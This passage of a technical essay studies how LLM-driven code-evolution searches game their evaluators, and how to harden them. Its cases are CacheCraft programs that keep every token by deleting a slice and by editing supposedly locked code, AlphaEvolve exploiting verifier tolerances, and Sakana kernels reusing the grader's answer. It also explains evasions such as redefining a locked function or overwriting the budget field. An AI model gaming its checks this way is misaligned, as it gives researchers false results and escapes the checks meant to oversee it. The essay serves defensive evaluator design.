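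Whether to allow access to software libraries is a harder choice. In EPLB, unrestricted access to PyTorch, a library for fast numerical computing, led the model to replace custom operations with ready-made ones for only trivial speedups. Cheng and colleagues conclude that restricting such access encourages new algorithms. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted edits into nine types and found that adding an external library was among the most likely to raise the score, although their automatic labels were unreliable for this type. A search guided by the score will therefore tend to add libraries if they are allowed.

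But the best EPLB program also depended on PyTorch. It replaced slow Python loops with PyTorch operations and assigned the experts to the GPUs in a zigzag order, so that busy and quiet experts alternated. It ran in 1.51 milliseconds, while a proprietary program that balanced the load equally well took 19.5. Banning PyTorch would have ruled out much of that gain. The October version recommends restricting the library when the goal is a new algorithm and providing it when the goal is speed.

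## An editable region that was not enforced: CacheCraft

CacheCraft, a system that searches for ways to shrink a language model's working memory, marked an editable block in its programs but had no code that rejected edits outside it. In three of its runs, the top-scoring program did not shrink the memory. Two of these programs resulted from edits inside the block, and the third resulted from edits to code that the researchers thought they had locked.

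### Cutting a model's memory to a budget

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token. The model uses them each time it produces a new token. This store, the *KV cache*, grows with the length of the text and can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues give an example in which the cache for 8,192 tokens takes about 4 gigabytes. Discarding three quarters of the tokens reduces it to 1 gigabyte.

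An *eviction policy* is a rule for choosing which tokens to discard. CacheCraft's policies run once, after the model has read the prompt and before it starts to answer. If the text has L tokens and the policy must discard a share r of them, it may keep

budget = L × (1 − r), rounded down.

With r = 0.88, the budget for a text of 4,096 tokens is 491 tokens. The model can't get the others back, so a good policy has to predict which tokens the answer will depend on.

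Poudel and colleagues judged policies with RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding a fact hidden in a long text. They ran the search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scores 95.7 out of 100 with its full cache on texts of about 4,000 tokens.

### Two functions and a staged evaluator

Each candidate program supplies two functions. `score_tokens(ctx)` returns a number for every token, much as `priority` did for every class in the weak Schur problem. `select_tokens_to_keep(ctx)` returns the positions of the tokens to keep. Their input, `ctx`, holds 17 measurements for each token, such as its position and the attention it received (how heavily the model weighted it when processing other tokens). `ctx` also holds general facts such as the budget.

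The search ran on OpenEvolve, and a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 wrote the edits. The evaluator had three stages:

1. Stage 0 checked the syntax and the imports.
2. Stage 1 ran the policy on 2% of the benchmark. A policy that scored below 45 went no further.
3. Stage 2 ran the survivors on a larger sample, 5 or 10% of the benchmark.

The search then ranked programs by 0.25 × S₁ + 0.75 × S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are the scores from the last two stages. In the longest run, about 12% of candidates got through, so the early stages saved most of the computing time.

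But both scores measured only the accuracy of the model's answers, and the formula gave no credit for a smaller cache. A model with its full cache answers about as well as it can, so the best policy by this measure keeps everything. Adding more accuracy tests would not have helped. Only the budget ruled out keeping everything, and at first no code in the search enforced the budget.

### A missing slice

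Poudel and colleagues ran four searches of 500 rounds each, with different settings for how varied the programs should be. Two searches produced policies that scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the 95.7 for a full cache, although each policy was meant to discard 88% of the tokens. The researchers counted the tokens and found that both policies kept all of them.

The model had deleted five characters, `[-k:]`, from the line that selects the tokens. An invented example with six tokens and a budget of two shows the effect:

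```python
tokens = ["The", "vault", "code", "is", "4821", "today"]
scores = np.array([0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.9, 0.3])
k = 2                                  # the budget

np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]       # [1, 4]: "vault" and "4821"
np.argpartition(scores, -k)            # e.g. [0, 3, 5, 2, 1, 4]: all six
```

`np.argpartition` returns the positions of all six tokens, rearranged so that the two with the highest scores come last. The slice `[-k:]` then takes those two. Without the slice, the policy returned all six positions, and the code around it kept every listed token without checking the list.

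With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, although they had scored the same without it. AdaSnapKV, an existing human-written policy, scored 70.6 on the same test, so neither search had found anything useful. Once a program keeps every token, its scoring function no longer affects the answers, so the search has no basis for preferring a good scoring function to a bad one.

A more moderate shortcut would have been harder to notice. ChunkKV, another existing policy, scores 69.2 when it keeps 12% of the tokens and 90.8 when it keeps 25%. The best policy CacheCraft produced scores 84.6 at 12%. A copy of ChunkKV that kept twice its allowance would therefore have appeared to set a plausible new record.

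### An output contract for the selected tokens

After finding the first shortcut, Poudel and colleagues added a check on the number of tokens returned. Their full output contract has three conditions, which come to a few lines of code:

```python
def check_output(kept, length, budget):
    if len(kept) != budget:
        reject("wrong number of tokens")
    if len(set(kept)) != len(kept):
        reject("repeated token")
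    if any(i < 0 or i >= length for i in kept):
        reject("no such token")
```

In the example with six tokens, [1, 4] passes and the list of all six fails the first test. The list [4, 4] has the right length but keeps only one token, so it fails the second. The list [4, −2] fails the third because −2 in Python means the second item from the end, which is token 4 again. Only the first test blocks a shortcut that would raise a policy's score here, while the other two mostly catch bugs, because a policy gains little by keeping fewer distinct tokens. A program that fails any test is invalid and gets no score, so it can't become a parent.

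The first test also depends on where `budget` comes from. Suppose the evaluator reads it from `ctx` after the policy has run. If `ctx` is an ordinary Python object, a policy could write:

```python
def score_tokens(ctx):
    ctx.cache_budget = ctx.kv_len      # the length of the whole text
    return ctx.attn_received
```

The selection code would then keep every token, and the length test would pass. Poudel and colleagues describe `ctx` as frozen, which should prevent this, and report that their policies only read these fields. Having the evaluator calculate the budget itself from L and r is still safer.

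A test for an exact length would reject the best policy, which Poudel and colleagues call FRC (Feature-Rich Compression), because FRC keeps or discards whole chunks of 20 tokens. A text of 4,096 tokens has 205 chunks, the last of them shorter. FRC keeps 12% of the chunks, rounded down to 24, which is usually 480 tokens instead of the 491 the test would require.

For policies of this type, the contract requires only that the list is not empty, that its entries are unique and in range, and that every text in a batch keeps the same number of tokens, which the chunk selector determines. These conditions set no upper limit, so a program that returned every token would meet them all. They are safe only if fixed code selects the chunks. Otherwise, limiting the list to the budget plus one chunk would rule out such programs and leave enough room for rounding.

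### The search rewrites the selection function

A revised starting file took the selection step away from the model. The editable block now contained only the scoring code, and `select_tokens_to_keep` came after it. In simplified form, the file looked like this:

```python
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def score_tokens(ctx):
    return 0.6 * ctx.attn_received + 0.4 * ctx.tail_attn_received
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

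def select_tokens_to_keep(ctx):        # outside the editable block
    scores = score_tokens(ctx)
    k = ctx.cache_budget
    return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

This is essentially the weak Schur design, in which the model's code ranks the options and fixed code makes the choice. Restricting the search in this way should have lowered scores very little. Poudel and colleagues compared two ways of selecting tokens with the same scoring rule, and chunks scored 84.6 while single tokens scored 84.7, so the function behind the shortcuts barely affected the quality of a policy that didn't use them.

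They started three runs of 1,500 rounds from this file, and one finished. By round 1073, its best program used a sensible rule with three measurements and scored 90.5 in Stage 1 and 90.7 in Stage 2. In round 1264, a new best program scored 96.1 and 95.6. The model had removed the same slice as before, this time from the function outside the block.

With the weights above, the overall score rose from about 90.7 to 95.7. An honest policy had almost no chance of matching that score, since the model scores about 95.7 with its full cache. The search didn't retain the program from round 1073, which belonged to a separate line of descent. Poudel and colleagues discarded the later result and reported the earlier program as the outcome of the run.

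Early in the same run, the model had also edited code outside the block on another island, cutting the definition of `ctx` from 22 fields to 5.

The program from round 1264 kept every token, so a working length test would have rejected it immediately. The paper's appendices conflict on whether the contract covered this run, but the test can't have been in force.

### Why the markers had no effect

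In OpenEvolve, the function `apply_diff` made a scoped edit by finding the old lines and replacing them with the new ones. It searched the whole file and did not check whether the lines were inside the marked block. OpenEvolve already had a function that could find the blocks, but `apply_diff` didn't use it. Python treats the markers as ordinary comments.

Poudel and colleagues had assumed that the framework would enforce the markers. It isn't clear what the model was told about them, because the default prompt doesn't mention them but another appendix to the paper describes an instruction to modify the marked block. But the prompt did contain the whole parent program, so the model could read the markers, a note that they protected the scoring logic, and a comment that placed the selection function outside the block.

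Another OpenEvolve user, Harshith35, had the same trouble with a Java task. The user reported in *Candidate evaluation issue* that an older Qwen model was changing code outside the blocks in a run of only three rounds.

CacheCraft's long run used the Qwen model with its reasoning mode turned off to save time. Poudel and colleagues expect a stronger reasoning model to stay within an unenforced boundary more often, and recommend using one where possible. They didn't test this, and even a rare violation can take over a search if it scores highest.

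### What "immutable" means in other frameworks

The Berkeley argument for scoped edits depends on the model being unable to change the code outside the block. Documentation often describes that code as fixed, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* calls it "immutable boilerplate". But Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to verify that the code is unchanged by comparing either the text or the parsed structure of the program. This advice may be only a precaution, and it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve has the same gap as OpenEvolve.

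The prompts that Poudel and colleagues describe don't match a proposed update to OpenEvolve's developer guide, which states that the model sees only the marked block when edits are scoped. If the model had seen only that block, it would have had trouble rewriting the selection function, because an edit has to quote the old lines.

Other developers enforce or check the boundary in code. One of ShinkaEvolve's automated tests, in *test edit base*, applies a full rewrite to a file with a footer labelled immutable, then compares the complete result with the expected text. A full rewrite with an enforced boundary gives better protection than a scoped edit without one. For use with OpenEvolve, Airbus wrote a function in *hub.solver.openevolve.code_utils* that returns true only if two programs have identical code outside their editable blocks.

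### The proposed repairs

Poudel and colleagues propose three changes:

- `apply_diff` should reject an edit if the old lines are outside every marked block. They estimate that this takes about ten lines of code.
- The prompt should name the rule and warn that OpenEvolve will discard edits outside the block.
- The evaluator should reject lists of the wrong length and policies that keep every token.

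The evaluator check is the most important of these, because it would have stopped the shortcut in all three runs. Rejecting edits outside the editable region would have stopped it in only one of them, the long run, since the first two programs had changed code that the model was allowed to edit. The sentence in the prompt might reduce the number of wasted rounds, but it can't guarantee anything. Poudel and colleagues have drafted a new starting file with the first and third changes, but none of their reported results use it.

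The model could get around even a strict `apply_diff` if the locked function shares a file with the editable block. When a Python file defines the same function twice, the later definition replaces the earlier one. If the block came last in the file, the model could write a second `select_tokens_to_keep` inside it and override the original. Because the edit would be inside the block, a comparison of the code outside would find no change.

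A separate file avoids this problem. The engine can load its own selection function and call the candidate only for scores. Google Cloud similarly recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file hidden from the model.

It is unclear whether OpenEvolve has adopted the repairs. Poudel and colleagues connect the gap to OpenEvolve's issue 281 and to two proposed code changes, 352 and 354. The documentation for OpenEvolve 0.4.0, released in September 2026, recommends listing in the prompt what the model must not change, and doesn't describe any enforcement of the markers. Poudel and colleagues report using version 0.5.1, a higher number than that release, so it is also unclear which code they ran. Anyone using the framework should test the boundary, for example by submitting an edit to a locked line and checking whether OpenEvolve rejects it.

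### Redesigning the interface after a plateau

These failures could matter only once the search found useful scoring rules, which took a long time. The first run started from a rule that combined five measurements: overall attention, attention from the end of the text, consistency across the model's attention heads (parallel parts that each weight the tokens differently), the size of the token's key, and the token's distance from the end. Although policies had to discard only 12% of the tokens, the best rule from this run scored just 76.9. Two further runs, each starting from the previous winner, reached 83.0 and 83.6.

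A fourth version also used the user's question and scored 85.5. Poudel and colleagues tested it at other settings, where it scored about 20 points below existing policies with 25% of the tokens discarded and about 40 points below with 83% discarded.

They took this as a sign that the design was wrong, not that the search needed more rounds. After reviewing published methods, they widened the set of measurements to 17, moved the search to 83% discarded, and adopted ChunkKV's chunks. They also wrote a new starting rule:

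score = 0.60 × local + 0.25 × density + 0.15 × maxhead

Here *local* is the attention a token received from the last 32 tokens, *density* is the average attention received in its neighborhood, and *maxhead* is the highest average attention from any one group of heads. The search started from this formula, which was already good, and could change it.

This rule scored 91.2 before the search began. The final run changed the weights to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, which added about 0.2 points and produced FRC. Poudel and colleagues say in one place that the run took 25 rounds and in another that it took 100. Their reported running time of about 3.5 hours, at 8.5 minutes a round, fits 25 rounds.

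With 88% of the tokens discarded, a rule from the original family scored 17.4. FRC scored 84.6, 14 points ahead of AdaSnapKV, the best existing policy in that test. The 15.4-point lead in the paper's abstract is over ChunkKV, which scored slightly lower than AdaSnapKV. With the same weights, FRC also ranked first among the policies tested on a second model and on longer texts whenever at least 75% of the tokens were discarded.

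Nearly all of this gain came from the redesign. But the researchers changed the measurements, the starting rule and the amount of compression together, and they chose the three measurements themselves. So the result doesn't show how much the interface alone contributed.

The two versions of the starting file offer a better comparison. Five runs of 500 rounds used the first version and began from the old five-measurement rule, with 83% of the tokens discarded. All 17 measurements were available, but no program used the ones that Poudel and colleagues later chose for FRC, and the best honest score was about 74. The revised file limited the editable block to the scoring code and listed the measurements as required fields, so the model could see their names in the code. One run of 500 rounds with this file reached 90.1. The narrower editable region seems to have helped the search, as the FunSearch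 skeleton did, but this was a single run and the file had changed in two ways.

The old and new rules also share a measurement. By the definitions in Poudel and colleagues' appendix, *local* in the new family is an exact copy of the original measurement of attention from the end of the text, although they write that none of the original five measurements survived. *Local* carries more than half of the weight in FRC. Used on its own with chunks, it scored 87.5 with 83% discarded.

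So unless chunks matter much more for this rule than for FRC, the first interface already allowed a rule worth about 87 points, and 2,500 rounds of search didn't find it. The best program from the first of those runs gave 65% of the weight to overall attention and only 22% to attention from the end. The starting point and the search method were therefore at least part of the problem. A test with a worse starting rule, based only on the size of each token's key, supports this. After 500 rounds, its best program scored 6.2, far below the 45 points needed to pass Stage 1.

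One program, from round 1073 of a single run, is the only evidence that a search can reach the FRC family by itself and combine all three measurements. The other two long runs stalled before saving any results, and the paper's deadline left no time to repeat them. Poudel and colleagues call the result suggestive and recommend at least three random seeds for any claim of this kind.

FRC also does badly on LongBench-v2, which asks questions about long documents. With 83% of the tokens discarded, it answered 18.7% correctly, compared with 26.4% for an existing policy based on key sizes. On the longest documents it got every question wrong. A 500-round search on this benchmark, starting from FRC, found nothing better. Poudel and colleagues suspect that an interface designed around finding facts in RULER lacks the measurements these questions require.

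## AlphaEvolve: inexact verifiers, and penalties in place of rejection

OpenEvolve took its editable blocks from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's original system. Many of AlphaEvolve's best-known results are shapes and functions described by long lists of decimal numbers. Computers usually handle such numbers approximately, so an evaluator can accept a result that breaks the rules by a tiny amount, even if the model can't edit the evaluator's code. The user must also choose whether to discard a program that fails a check or keep it with a lower score.

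### From one function to a whole file

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program, with markers around the parts to improve, and a function named `evaluate` that returns one or more scores to maximise. The code outside the markers "forms a skeleton that ties the evolved pieces together" (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The marked code can start as crudely as a function that returns a constant. In the commercial version, the model receives only the marked code by default, according to Google Cloud.

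FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any language, and one evaluation can take hours. Novikov and colleagues tested whether being able to change more of the program helped in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. A version that could change only the loss function (the quantity that a numerical optimiser tries to reduce) did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs.

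Users can still choose a narrow interface. For Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, AlphaEvolve evolved a function that only gives each machine a priority. Borg determines which machines have room for the job, so Novikov and colleagues call the decisions "effectively correct by construction". The phrase is more accurate here than in the Berkeley study, because fixed code does the checking. The new function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.

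For mathematics they mostly chose the opposite extreme. Each candidate is a complete search program, which receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. The evaluator assesses only the object, so the program may use any method, as may SAT solvers that supply proofs. The evaluation is then only as reliable as the *verifier*, the part of the evaluator that checks the object. A single program can try millions of objects, and in some setups it can call the scoring function during the search, so it is likely to run into even a rare error in the verifier.

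### Conditions checked at too few points

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36. The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup, but they don't say how many of the 67 problems this affected. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating" such exploits.

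One cause they name is a verifier that tests a condition only at selected points, though the condition should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.25)² − 0.002 passes, since its lowest tested value is 0.0005, but it equals −0.002 at x = 0.25.

Something similar went wrong in the first problem they tried, which was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. The model could propose any function, and the code estimated the areas numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe these functions, but code that samples heights at fixed points can miss a narrow spike between two points. If it misses part of the total area, which is in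 the denominator, the score rises.

They would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, which can be written as lists of heights. The overlap between such a function and a shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so the code can find the smallest overlap exactly by checking those shifts and the ends of the range. They didn't rerun this problem, but the same restriction led to improved bounds on several related problems.

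In another problem, the verifier was wrong in a different way between the points it calculated. The task was to find how few triangles a large network can contain, given the share of all possible links that are present. Each program described 100 networks. The verifier plotted each network's share of possible triangles against its share of links, joined the points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area being better.

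The true minimum is a curve that bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line joining those points can pass below it. For example, a network with 1/2 of the possible links can have no triangles, and one with 2/3 of them can have as few as 2/9 (0.222) of the possible triangles. The line gives 0.111 halfway between these two points, but the true minimum there is 0.119. The search chose points so that the lines between them cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and got a smaller area than any set of real networks allows.

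The repair used two known facts: the minimum never falls as links are added, and it rises at most three times as fast as the share of links. The new code draws two lines from each point, a flat one to the left and one that climbs to the right with slope 3, then measures the area below all of them. Halfway between the two example points, these lines give 0.222 and 0.25, and the code uses the lower value. This is well above 0.119, but adding points brings it down. It never falls below the true curve, so any inaccuracy now counts against the program. With this score, the search converged on the right answer.

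The researchers applied the same principle to a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around two corners of a corridor. Standard software for intersecting shapes accumulated errors that they couldn't control, so they divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, which is below their estimate of 1.84 but above the estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier designs.

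### A constraint satisfied only within a tolerance

Suppose a program has to fit ten equal rods end to end into a box of length 1, and its score is the length of a rod. The best possible score is 0.1. Three such rods should end at exactly 0.3, but a strict check in Python fails:

```python
0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 <= 0.3             # False: the sum is 0.30000000000000004
0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 <= 0.3 + 1e-6      # True, with a tolerance
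3 * Fraction(1, 10) <= Fraction(3, 10)   # True, in exact arithmetic
```

To avoid rejecting correct answers, the designer lets neighbouring rods overlap by up to a millionth. The ten rods have nine joints, so their total length can reach 1.000009, and each rod can be 0.1000009 long. Rods of that length pass the check and score above the true maximum, although they don't fit.

Ordinary optimisation is enough to exploit this loophole, because the best solutions to packing problems lie at the limits of the constraints and an optimiser uses whatever slack the check allows. The false gain can also look like a normal result, since real improvements can be tiny. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. A tolerance therefore has to be far smaller than the improvements the search is meant to find.

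The direction of the tolerance matters too. Georgiev and colleagues print their scoring code for a puzzle in which stacked blocks of length 1 extend past the edge of a table. Four blocks can reach 25/24, or about 1.0417. The code lets the blocks above each joint balance up to one tolerance beyond the block that supports them, but it requires the whole stack to balance at least one tolerance inside the table's edge. For four blocks, the three lenient checks add 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 13/12 of a tolerance to the reach, and the strict check subtracts one. The code therefore accepts a stack that reaches 1/12 of a tolerance too far and would fall over. The evolved program stopped two tolerances short of the known maximum, so it didn't use this slack, although the model's explanation mentions the tolerance by name.

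### Exact arithmetic and its costs

Fractions remove the problem for the rods, and whole numbers do the same for some harder tasks. A faster method for multiplying matrices corresponds to a table of numbers that must satisfy a set of equations exactly. Novikov and colleagues rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the equations, so a table got no credit for satisfying them only approximately. They also asked for such values in the prompt, and the evolved program added a term that pulled its numbers towards them. The search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

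Exact checks are slower, however. For one problem about functions and their frequencies, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast but exploitable verifier with a slower one that used fractions. Exact checks can also restrict the search. To count how often points lie exactly on lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, which excludes some arrangements possible in the plane.

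If rounding is unavoidable, the code can reject the inputs most affected by it. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, numerical errors could have let nearly parallel cylinders pass as a solution, so the researchers required every contact to lie within a cube of side 100. In a problem about points that form convex polygons, they gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points almost in line.

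An approximate result can also be the starting point for a proof. The kissing problem is to arrange as many spheres as possible around a central sphere of the same size so that all touch it and none overlap. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Once the total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results were enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

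*Interval arithmetic* can support such proofs. It stores each number as a range certain to contain the true value, so a program can prove that a quantity is positive if its whole range is above zero. Georgiev and colleagues suggest Arb, an interval arithmetic library, for their results on *spherical designs*, which are sets of points on a sphere with special averaging properties. They accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸ and left the proof for later. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result, so a small error is not enough.

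### When breaking a rule pays

When a check finds a violation, the evaluator can reject the program or lower its score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends both, for different failures. A program that doesn't compile or breaks a safety policy gets a large negative score, such as −10,000. A program that runs but gives some wrong results gets partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four of five tests. The page advises graded penalties even for constraints that a usable solution must satisfy, because they give the search a measure of how close a program is to being valid.

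But Google Cloud also warns that the search may find that ignoring the constraints gives a higher total. Its formula is

objective = score − w × penalty,

where w is a weight that the user chooses. Suppose a valid program has score S, and breaking a rule would raise the score by g and incur a penalty p. The new objective is S + g − w × p, which is higher than S whenever g > w × p. The violation therefore pays if its gain in score exceeds w times its penalty.

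In the delivery example, let the score be minus the driving time in minutes and the penalty be the number of undelivered parcels. Skipping a parcel in town saves 4 minutes, while skipping one for a remote farm saves 25.

| Program | Minutes | Undelivered | Objective, w = 3 | Objective, w = 10 | Objective, w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers everything | 400 | 0 | −400 | −400 | −400 |
| Skips ten parcels in town | 360 | 10 | −390 | −460 | −660 |
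| Skips the farm | 375 | 1 | −378 | −385 | −405 |

A weight of 10 is enough to deter skipping the parcels in town, but not enough to deter skipping the farm. The weight has to exceed the largest gain per unit of penalty, which is 25 here, and not just the average. It also depends on the penalty's units. If the penalty is the share of the sixty parcels that are undelivered, skipping the farm adds a weighted penalty of only w/60, so the weight w has to exceed 1,500.

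Google Cloud advises raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions which break the rule are invalid. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which covers how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

For some penalties, no weight is high enough. Five squares with sides of 1 fit into a larger square with sides of 2.707, and into none smaller. Four of them sit in the corners, and the fifth is in the middle, turned by 45 degrees. If the outer square shrinks by a small amount δ, the corners of the four squares cut into the middle one, and the overlaps have a total area of 2δ². If the goal is to minimise the side length plus w times the overlap, the result is

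2.707 − δ + 2wδ².

This is lowest at δ = 1/(4w), where it is 1/(8w) better than the valid packing. With w = 1, the invalid packing scores 2.582. With w = 100, the advantage shrinks to 0.00125. Raising w further never removes it, because the saving exceeds the penalty whenever δ is small enough.

Georgiev and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the overlapping area in their packing problems, and say they chose it so that no locally best arrangement contains overlaps. The five squares show that this can't be true for all shapes. Their published packings may still be correct, but a packing found this way needs a separate check. For the five squares, a penalty on the depth of the overlaps would work better. The four depths add up to about 2.8δ, so even with a weight of 1 the penalty is larger than the saving.

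Sometimes a penalty is provably large enough. In a problem about choosing numbers from 1 to N, the score was the share of numbers chosen, minus 1 for each pair that broke the rule. The share can't exceed 1, so a set with even one bad pair can't score above zero.

Another approach is to ensure that a program gains nothing by violating a constraint. In the kissing problem, the researchers fixed the number of spheres in advance and scored only their overlap, so a program couldn't add a sphere by allowing a little overlap.

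### The case for penalties and the case for rejection

Outright rejection treats a route planner that loses one parcel the same as one that loses all sixty. If nearly every early candidate is invalid, the search has little to build on. A near-valid program may also contain a good idea, such as a clever way to group addresses, that a small correction would make usable.

For the cylinder problem, Georgiev and colleagues used a graded score that measured how far each pair was from touching, rather than counting the touching pairs and giving illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity. They report that this made the search faster and more successful, but give no figures for the comparison. For seven cylinders, the error fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours.

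A search can reach a small violation even when no valid solution exists. In the problem about convex polygons, one task was to place 17 points so that no six of them form a convex hexagon. The search found an arrangement with one such hexagon, but mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible.

The main argument for rejection is that a penalised program can still win, as in the table, or pass on its code. Even with w = 30, the program that skips the farm scores −405, ahead of a valid program that needs 430 minutes. This makes it more likely to become a parent, and its children may skip the farm too. CacheCraft's repaired contract avoids this by giving invalid programs no score, whereas the Berkeley researchers recommend including correctness in the score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as returning only top-ranked,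 correct programs to its database.

Rejection can work well when valid results are easy to produce. In one packing problem, Georgiev and colleagues gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement with overlapping squares, and the search still matched the best known results for seven numbers of squares, though not for some larger numbers. A search program can also use penalties internally, so that it has a gradient to follow, even if the evaluator accepts only valid arrangements at the end.

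A large negative number can fail to reject a bad program. If the evaluator subtracted 10,000 from the score instead of replacing it with −10,000, the circle-packing hack that scored above ten billion would still win. A replacement value can also be too high. Another of the 67 problems is to minimise the energy of charged particles on a sphere, and the best known energy for 282 particles is about 37,147. AlphaEvolve maximises scores, so this result would count as −37,147, and a failed program given −10,000 would rank above it. Another Google Cloud page suggests −10¹², which is low enough for this problem.

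### Keeping near misses without letting them win

An evaluator can rank every valid program above every invalid one and still distinguish between the invalid ones:

```python
def evaluate(result):
    violation = measure_violation(result)   # 0 if every rule holds
    if violation > 0:
        return -violation                   # no credit for performance
    return performance(result)              # always positive
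```

No weight is necessary, because an invalid program gets no credit for its performance. A planner that loses one parcel scores −1 and one that loses ten scores −10, so the search can make progress before it finds its first valid program. After that, nearly valid programs rank below every valid one, and the search soon drops them along with any good ideas they contain.

It makes sense to combine infinite and finite penalties if some violations are much worse than others. For a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues gave overlapping tiles an infinite penalty. They penalized a row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares by only 1 for each square too many or too few.

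A search can keep good ideas for longer by storing near misses in a separate archive. It might draw one parent in ten from there and show the model which rule the program broke. A child that passes every check goes into the main archive, and one that fails goes back into the archive of failures or is dropped. Only the main archive can supply the final answer, so a program that fails a check can't win however high its score. However, the search spends computing time on descendants that never become valid. The separation also works only for violations that the verifier detects, so the program that produced rods 0.1000009 long would still enter the main archive.

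A simpler option is to reject the program but include the reason in a later prompt. That prompt would include the fact that the planner lost three parcels, but the planner would never become a parent. Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent on whether AlphaEvolve supports this. According to its description of the evaluation process, error logs go into later prompts, but according to its page on evaluator patterns, AlphaEvolve doesn't use the logs of programs that fail validation to guide the search.

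## Programs that share memory with their grader: GPU kernels

AlphaEvolve's mathematical verifiers receive a finished object, such as a list of coordinates. When the goal is faster code, the grader has to run the candidate and time it, often in the same process that holds the correct answer. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for GPU kernels. Within days, an outside user found that one of the kernels passed its test by reusing the answer the grader had just computed.

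### How a kernel is scored

A GPU *kernel* (unrelated to the operating-system kernel in Hydra) is a small program that a graphics processor runs on many pieces of data at once. PyTorch supplies kernels for the common operations in a neural network, and the model's task is to write faster replacements.

The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford. It has 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole networks. Each task comes with a reference written in PyTorch and a function that generates random inputs. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, give the official rule. On five random inputs, every output value y′ must be close to the reference value y:

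|y′ − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |y|.

The score of a kernel that passes is its speed-up, the reference's running time divided by its own.

The model writes the whole routine, usually including the Python code that calls it, so there is no engine to check individual moves. According to *KREX* (2026), a typical benchmarking command compiles the candidate, generates inputs, compares the output with the reference and then times the kernel, often in a Python environment that already contains the reference and the inputs. Read-only Python objects, which protected the other engines, offer little protection here because the candidate includes compiled code that can read and write memory directly.

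### The AI CUDA Engineer

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sakana's system translated PyTorch code into CUDA and then evolved faster versions. Each prompt showed the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest. The system also kept an archive of successful kernels to use as examples for other tasks. A kernel with a false speed-up could therefore influence later candidates both for its own task and for others.

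The announcement, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 401*, promised "speedups as high as 10—100x". The median speedup was far smaller, at 1.34x across all 250 tasks and 1.52x across the 186 tasks where the new kernel at least matched PyTorch. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, which let other people test them.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reported at the time of the announcement that Sakana had already discarded some early results because of one form of cheating, in which kernels reused output from an earlier PyTorch run.

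Then a Twitter user, main_horse, tested a released kernel and found that it passed only if the reference ran first. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, tightened the grader and promised a revised paper. Sakana wrote that the exploit occurred in "a number of cases" in its statement and "a small percentage of cases" in the corrected report, but gave no count in either. According to a Nikkei Asia headline relayed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, the chief executive expected the real gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

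### How the right answer ended up in the candidate's output

An invented example shows how this can happen. The task is to multiply two square matrices that contain only zeros above the diagonal.

```python
def reference(A, B):
    product = A @ B                # block 1 holds the answer
    return torch.tril(product)     # block 2 holds a copy of it

def candidate(A, B):
    return torch.empty_like(A)     # requests memory, calculates nothing

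expected = reference(A, B)
result = candidate(A, B)
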